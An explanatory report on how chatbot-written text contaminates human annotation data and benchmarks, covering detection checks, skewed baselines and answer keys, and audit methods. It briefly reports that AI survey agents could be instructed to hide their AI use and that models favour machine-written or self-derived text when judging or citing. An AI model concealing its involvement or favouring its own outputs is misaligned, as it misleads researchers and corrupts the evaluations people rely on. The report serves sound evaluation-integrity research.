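Dolezal and colleagues expect later training to avoid most of the damage because it mainly uses newly generated data or simulated environments. The argument is strong for environments. When a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes a set of tests, there is no annotator who could substitute a chatbot's opinion for their own. The argument is much weaker for new human labels, because an annotator in 2026 can easily consult a capable chatbot, whereas a preference label from 2021 is almost certainly a person's. It doesn't apply to forum votes, which are taken directly from the web as preference data.

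New human data also comes from workers who have reasons to hurry. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for the data company Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all had helped to train language models, for instance by writing prompts or rating outputs. Dolezal and colleagues similarly hired 50 people through Prolific to check factual claims from web pages, a job that a worker could easily hand to a chatbot. Nobody has established how strongly pay affects workers' use of AI. AEA RCT Registry's *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* describes a trial, due to end on 31 December 2026, on whether payments and bonuses change how often survey respondents use AI.

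### What each check misses

Typing logs work well for written feedback but are much less useful for preference labels, since an annotator can photograph the screen with a phone, ask a chatbot, and click the option it picks. Blocking copy and paste also has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the logging. Browser agents leave different traces. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, while Claude's filled in text without triggering any keyboard events, which suggests that no person typed it.

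Asking people whether they used AI catches only some of them. In Veselovsky and colleagues' second Prolific study, 31 workers left near-certain evidence of AI use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. Asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. In Xu and Malkin's tests of AI agents, Claude's disclosed its use of AI in 34 of the 35 surveys it completed and Gemini's refused to take part, but an operator could tell an agent to lie.

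Hidden test items usually have one obviously right answer, so a chatbot passes them. Items on which people and chatbots tend to differ are more useful. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with, and 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the 153 others. A developer could plant comparisons in which most people prefer one response and popular chatbots prefer the other. This would flag some honest annotators with unusual tastes, and each new model might require new items.

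Some tests detect only automated accounts. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hides a number in a moving image, and 181 of 182 managers recruited through Prolific read it correctly, in about 11 seconds on average. A person who passes this test can still use a chatbot for every label.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check how carefully ordinary chatbot users choose between two answers. One answer comes from a stronger model, and users who rarely prefer it are probably not paying attention. But users who copied another chatbot's verdicts would probably prefer the stronger model's answer too, so they would look highly attentive.

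*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for information in an annotator's labels that a chatbot couldn't have supplied. The developer first has a chatbot label the same comparisons. Among 100 comparisons on which the chatbot chose A, two careful annotators might each choose A on 60 and agree with each other on 76. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on only 52 (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), so they must both be responding to something in the answers that the chatbot's label doesn't capture. An annotator who copies the chatbot chooses A nearly every time and agrees with the careful ones no more often than chance predicts.

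They tested this on 10,461 real comparisons after replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. On average, their score ranked a real annotator above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple agreement score. In the worst tenth of trials, the simple agreement score was right 40% of the time or less, which is worse than chance. The method works best if the developer correctly guesses which chatbot the cheats used, and it needs several people to label each comparison. It is designed to catch people who copy some labels outright, so it could miss an annotator who blends their own view with the chatbot's.

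Supervised annotators in a room without phones give the best evidence of what people choose unaided. Having them label a whole dataset is too expensive, but a developer can have them relabel a random sample and compare their choices with the full dataset. In the earlier example, the supervised group would choose A 45% of the time, the chatbot chooses A 80% of the time, and 55.5% of the labels in the full dataset are A. The estimated share of copied labels is (55.5 − 45) / (80 − 45), or 30%. With 500 supervised labels, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 38%, even if the other two figures are exact.

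The estimate also assumes that the supervised group has the same tastes as the original annotators. If people willing to come to an office chose A 50% of the time, the same calculation would give 18%. Having the original annotators do some of their work under supervision would remove that difference, although those who rely most on chatbots may be the least willing to come.

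## Checking evaluations that use web text as the right answer

Evaluations can have the same weakness as preference data, because many take their right answers from text that people supposedly wrote. A benchmark (a fixed set of test items) might copy its correct answers from web pages or compare a model's behaviour with that of people on a forum. If a language model wrote those pages or posts, the evaluation measures how closely one model agrees with another.

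This differs from ordinary test leakage, in which a model has seen the test during training. Researchers usually look for leakage by searching the training corpus for the test's text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), for example, takes 50-character strings from each test item and classes the item as "dirty" if at least 80% of them appear in the corpus. Such a search can show that a model may have memorised an answer, but not whether the answer is right or who wrote it.

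The usual remedy for leakage is to use newer items, but their reference answers are more likely to be machine written. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared six models on an older fact-checking benchmark, AVeriTeC, and a newer one, ClaimReview2025Q4. It measured how closely the evidence in each model's fact-check matched the evidence in a published article about the same claim. All six models showed less leakage on the newer set. But the comparison treats the published articles as human written, which is a riskier assumption for late 2025 than for the years before ChatGPT.

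### Where the right answers come from

Answer keys are the simplest case to check. MS MARCO, a question-answering benchmark from 2016, pairs search queries with reference answers that people have validated. No chatbot could have written those answers, although most models have probably seen them. Most models probably haven't seen the answers in ClaimReview2025Q4, but a chatbot could have written them.

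Other evaluations compare a model's output with a human reference text. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a set of reference translations in 101 languages. One company translated the sentences, and another scored the results from 0 to 100 and sent poor ones back for retranslation. The translations predate ChatGPT, but translators could still have used older translation software. In one workflow, the developers therefore compared the translations with the output of commercial translation engines, which should expose a translator who had pasted in a machine's version.

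Testers use a human baseline to see how a model's behavior differs from people's. Scruples, a 2020 benchmark of moral judgment, takes its verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. ELEPHANT, a 2025 test of flattery, uses the same forum. Scruples is old enough that chatbot-written verdicts aren't a concern, but a newer collection might contain them. Suppose people blame the poster in 60% of threads and a chatbot does so in 30%, a gap of 30 points. If similar chatbots had written a quarter of the supposedly human verdicts, the human figure would fall to 52.5% and the gap to 22.5 points. The chatbot would then look a quarter less flattering, even though its behavior was the same.

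Peer reviews can also serve as a baseline. *PRAIB* (2026) compares AI reviews of research papers with human reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, the human reviews average 39.1, while reviews by general-purpose models average between 13.7 and 21.3. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified about a tenth of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews, so a baseline from recent years would probably understate this gap.

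Detector benchmarks need texts known to be written by humans, so RAID and He, Govindan and colleagues used old ones. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on scientific writing, uses arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised, so nobody can have rewritten them with a chatbot since.

When a test lets a model search the live web, the pages it searches can change between runs. *Synthetic Sources* took its questions on politics and health from Search Arena, a collection of 24,069 conversations between users and search-enabled models from March to May 2025. Anyone who repeats those questions now will be testing models on a different web. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) collected the pages ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions, most of which asked it to compare things such as restaurants or products. A detector flagged 38.9% of the pages cited in January 2026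 and 42.7% of those cited in June. These shares are high partly because companies publish many pages aimed at such questions, and partly because the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI.

### A perfect detector with a 35% false positive rate

Suppose a tester collected new English web pages in mid-2025 and labelled them all as human-written. About 35% of them would be machine generated, according to Dolezal and colleagues' figures. A perfect detector would flag exactly those pages, so the tester would record a false positive rate of 35% when the true rate is zero.

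A poor detector that catches half of the machine-generated pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would have a measured false positive rate of 18% (0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 1%). The tester would conclude that it wrongly flags about half as many pages as the perfect detector.

Using these pages to set a detector's cutoff would do even more damage. If the tester wants a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag only one page in every 100, and 35 of those 100 are machine generated. Even if every flag were correct, the detector would catch less than 3% of the machine-generated pages.

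An error of almost this size occurred in *DetectRL* (2024), a benchmark that tests detectors on academic abstracts, news, stories and reviews. Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that 336 of the 1,008 "human" records in one of its evaluation sets contained machine text, as did 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. A perfect detector would have a measured false positive rate of 33% on that evaluation set, and a detector trained on the faulty data would learn to label a lot of machine text as human. The cause was a mistake in how the benchmark's developers split their data, not machine text on the web. The original collection has the right labels, so Shill and Nandi sampled from that instead.

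Recent text usually has no reliable labels. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 US news articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 to test detectors on text that none of them could have seen in training. They labeled the articles with Pangram 4.1, which classified 188 as AI and 812 as human, then tested five other detectors against those labels. A "false positive" in this test is therefore only an article that a detector classified as AI and Pangram classified as human. If Pangram had missed 20 machine-written articles, a perfect detector would flag them and have a measured false positive rate of about 2.5% (20 of 812).

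### An answer key that contains a model's mistakes

An answer key with errors can also reward the wrong model. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions because it came from pages that a chatbot wrote. Models A and B each answer 80% of the other 90 questions correctly. On the 10 questions with a wrong key, a model gets a point only by repeating the chatbot's mistake. Model A repeats half of these mistakes, perhaps because it is closely related to the chatbot or learned from the same pages, while Model B repeats 5%.

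| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 90 correctly keyed questions | 72 | 72 |
| Points on the 10 wrongly keyed questions | 5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 77% | 72.5% |
| True accuracy | At most 77% | 80% |

(The last row assumes that B is also right on 80% of the wrongly keyed questions. A can't be right on more than half of them, because it gives the key's wrong answer on the other half.)

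Model A scores 4.5 points higher than B even though B is more accurate. B would have to get 85% of the correctly keyed questions right to match A's score. A developer who used this benchmark to choose between them would pick the worse model. In a test of truthfulness, the shared mistakes could be the falsehoods that the test is supposed to catch.

This damage comes from errors in the answer key, whoever wrote it. If a chatbot wrote every answer and all of them were right, the test would still measure accuracy. Authorship does matter when the text is used as a human baseline, because a chatbot's opinion about a family quarrel, however sensible, isn't evidence of what people think.

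### Models and search systems that favour machine text

A correct answer key may not be enough if a language model does the judging. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose its own advertisements 88% of the time, while human research assistants chose them 28% of the time. But when the choice was between summaries of scientific papers, the assistants chose GPT-4's 60% of the time, so the models' preference for machine text in that test may partly reflect better writing.

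Testers often use a judge from a different company to avoid bias, but this probably doesn't remove it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from a later version of the experiment, in which five models judged texts by all five. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points more than their general preference for machine text would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). These five models are now old, and newer judges may behave differently.

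The order of the two texts also affected these judges, deciding their choice for a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded this effect. Both studies therefore presented each pair in both orders, which prevents order from favouring either text but can make a strong preference look weaker.

Search systems can also favour machine text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions of the same meaning. Neural retrievers rank passages by how well their meaning fits a query. The five trained mainly on labels of which passages are relevant favoured the machine versions in all 14 collections, though some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

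Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, and the retrievers' preferences moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons. The passages that annotators had marked as relevant were easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection. Machine text is also easier to predict, so the retrievers may have learned to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. That can explain only part of the effect, because predictability was very weakly related to the retrievers' scores. MS MARCO is from 2016, so training on data from before chatbots can still make a search system favour their writing.

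This bias could change what a live-web test measures without changing the scores. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions, then gradually added articles that a small model had written by combining those pages. When machine-written articles made up half of the pool, they took 68% of the top ten places with a keyword-based ranker and 76% with a language-model ranker. At two-thirds of the pool, they took about 80% with either ranker.

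The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68% and 71% throughout, so a tester looking only at accuracy would miss the change in sources. The rankers weren't necessarily responding to machine style, because the generated articles were also correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), and Yu and colleagues had told the model to include search keywords.

Druck and Smith found that GPT-5.2 was especially likely to cite articles based on its own answers. When it answered questions from a set of web pages, it cited 9.4% of the machine-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for quality. It cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, and quality explained only part of this higher rate.

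This is compatible with the advertising experiments because both texts there described the same product. Web pages can give different answers, and a model may prefer the page that matches its own answer. Druck and Smith couldn't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. Either way, if people publish a model's answers online, a later live-web test may partly measure how readily the model repeats them.

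### Audits and repairs

Published audits for machine text mainly cover detector benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many answers, reference translations or forum verdicts in a widely used benchmark came from a language model. It is therefore unknown how much machine text those evaluations contain, and the examples above show only how a given amount would affect them.

Texts that a benchmark correctly labels as machine written can also be flawed. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched DetectRL's 56,000 machine texts for giveaway phrases and found possible cases in 20,325, including 98.5% of the texts by an early Claude model. Most of Claude's texts began with phrases such as "Here is". A detector trained on these texts can learn to rely on such a phrase, and someone could then get a human text flagged by adding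 the phrase at the start.

To repair the benchmark, Dingfelder and Riess removed the model's refusals, deleted the introductory sentences and had GPT-4.1 mini clean up texts that their rules had cut badly. Detectors trained on the repaired benchmark were harder to fool. Cleaning with a model is acceptable for texts that are supposed to be machine written, but it would put machine writing into human texts.

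*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, shows how to check the human texts. All were published online before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and a native speaker read each one. The speaker could reject a text for several reasons, including that it read like machine translation, which a date cutoff alone would miss. A language model given a similar task agreed with the speaker on 79% of items, but it was not a good substitute because much of that agreement could be chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.41).

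Automatic checks are least reliable when errors are common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled document images. One standard check trains a model on the labels and flags labels that differ from the model's predictions. In this collection, many labels were wrong in the same way, so the model learned the mistake and repeated it with high confidence.

The same thing could happen to a developer who asks a chatbot to check an answer key. Suppose the key has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the checker is Model A from the earlier example. It disagrees with 50 of the wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones. The developer has to review 230 disagreements to find 50 errors, and the other 50 errors stay in the key.

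### What to check, and in what order

Checking one of these evaluations starts with finding out when its source text was written. The benchmark's release date is a poor guide, because a 2026 benchmark may use text from 2015 and a 2023 one may use forum posts from the month before. If the developers don't date individual items, a web archive can often show when a page's current wording first appeared.

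If a page has changed, testers should prefer an archived copy from the control period. Text from that period can still be machine translated, so texts in languages other than English also need a reader like the one in the Kazakh study.

Next, people should re-verify a random sample by hand. For an answer key, they should work out each answer from reliable sources before seeing the existing answer. They should not use chatbots, as paid annotators often do. If they find 20 errors in 200 items, the error rate in the whole key is probably between 6% and 15%. If they find none, the rate is probably below 2%. Checking 200 answers is affordable for most benchmarks and doesn't require knowing who wrote them.

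Reference texts and human baselines are harder to verify, because most people can't recognise machine writing and a short verdict gives a detector little text to analyse. The best evidence is usually the text's date or a record of how the developers collected it. If they have neither, they can collect a small new sample from supervised people and compare it with the existing baseline.

Testers should then report results separately by the date of the source text. In the earlier example, if all the wrong answers came from pages written after 2022, Models A and B would tie on the older questions and A would lead on the newer ones. That pattern would justify rechecking the newer answers, although A might also lead because it was trained more recently. The comparison needs many questions, because with only 200 newer ones, chance alone could easily produce a lead of 4.5 points.

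A detector benchmark needs one more check when its human texts are old and its machine texts are new, because a detector could learn to recognise the period instead of the author. Desai and colleagues tested for this by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and counting how many verdicts changed. They also ran two language models on 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was about the same as on the fiction in their main collection, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the older stories.

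For a live-web test, testers need to date the answer key and also save the pages that each model read, so that they can run a detector on those pages and repeat the test with them. If two models searched in different months, part of the difference in their scores may come from changes in the web.

As in pretraining, the main drawback of old text is that it contains nothing about recent events, so it can't test knowledge of them. It is also more likely to be in the training data, as *SnapJudge* acknowledges about its own papers, so testers who use it to avoid machine-written answers may get more leakage.

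For recent facts, a better source is a record whose accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote the page, such as an official vote count, a court's ruling or an instrument reading. No such record exists for what people currently consider rude or unfair. To measure that, testers have to ask people directly, under conditions where a chatbot can't answer for them.
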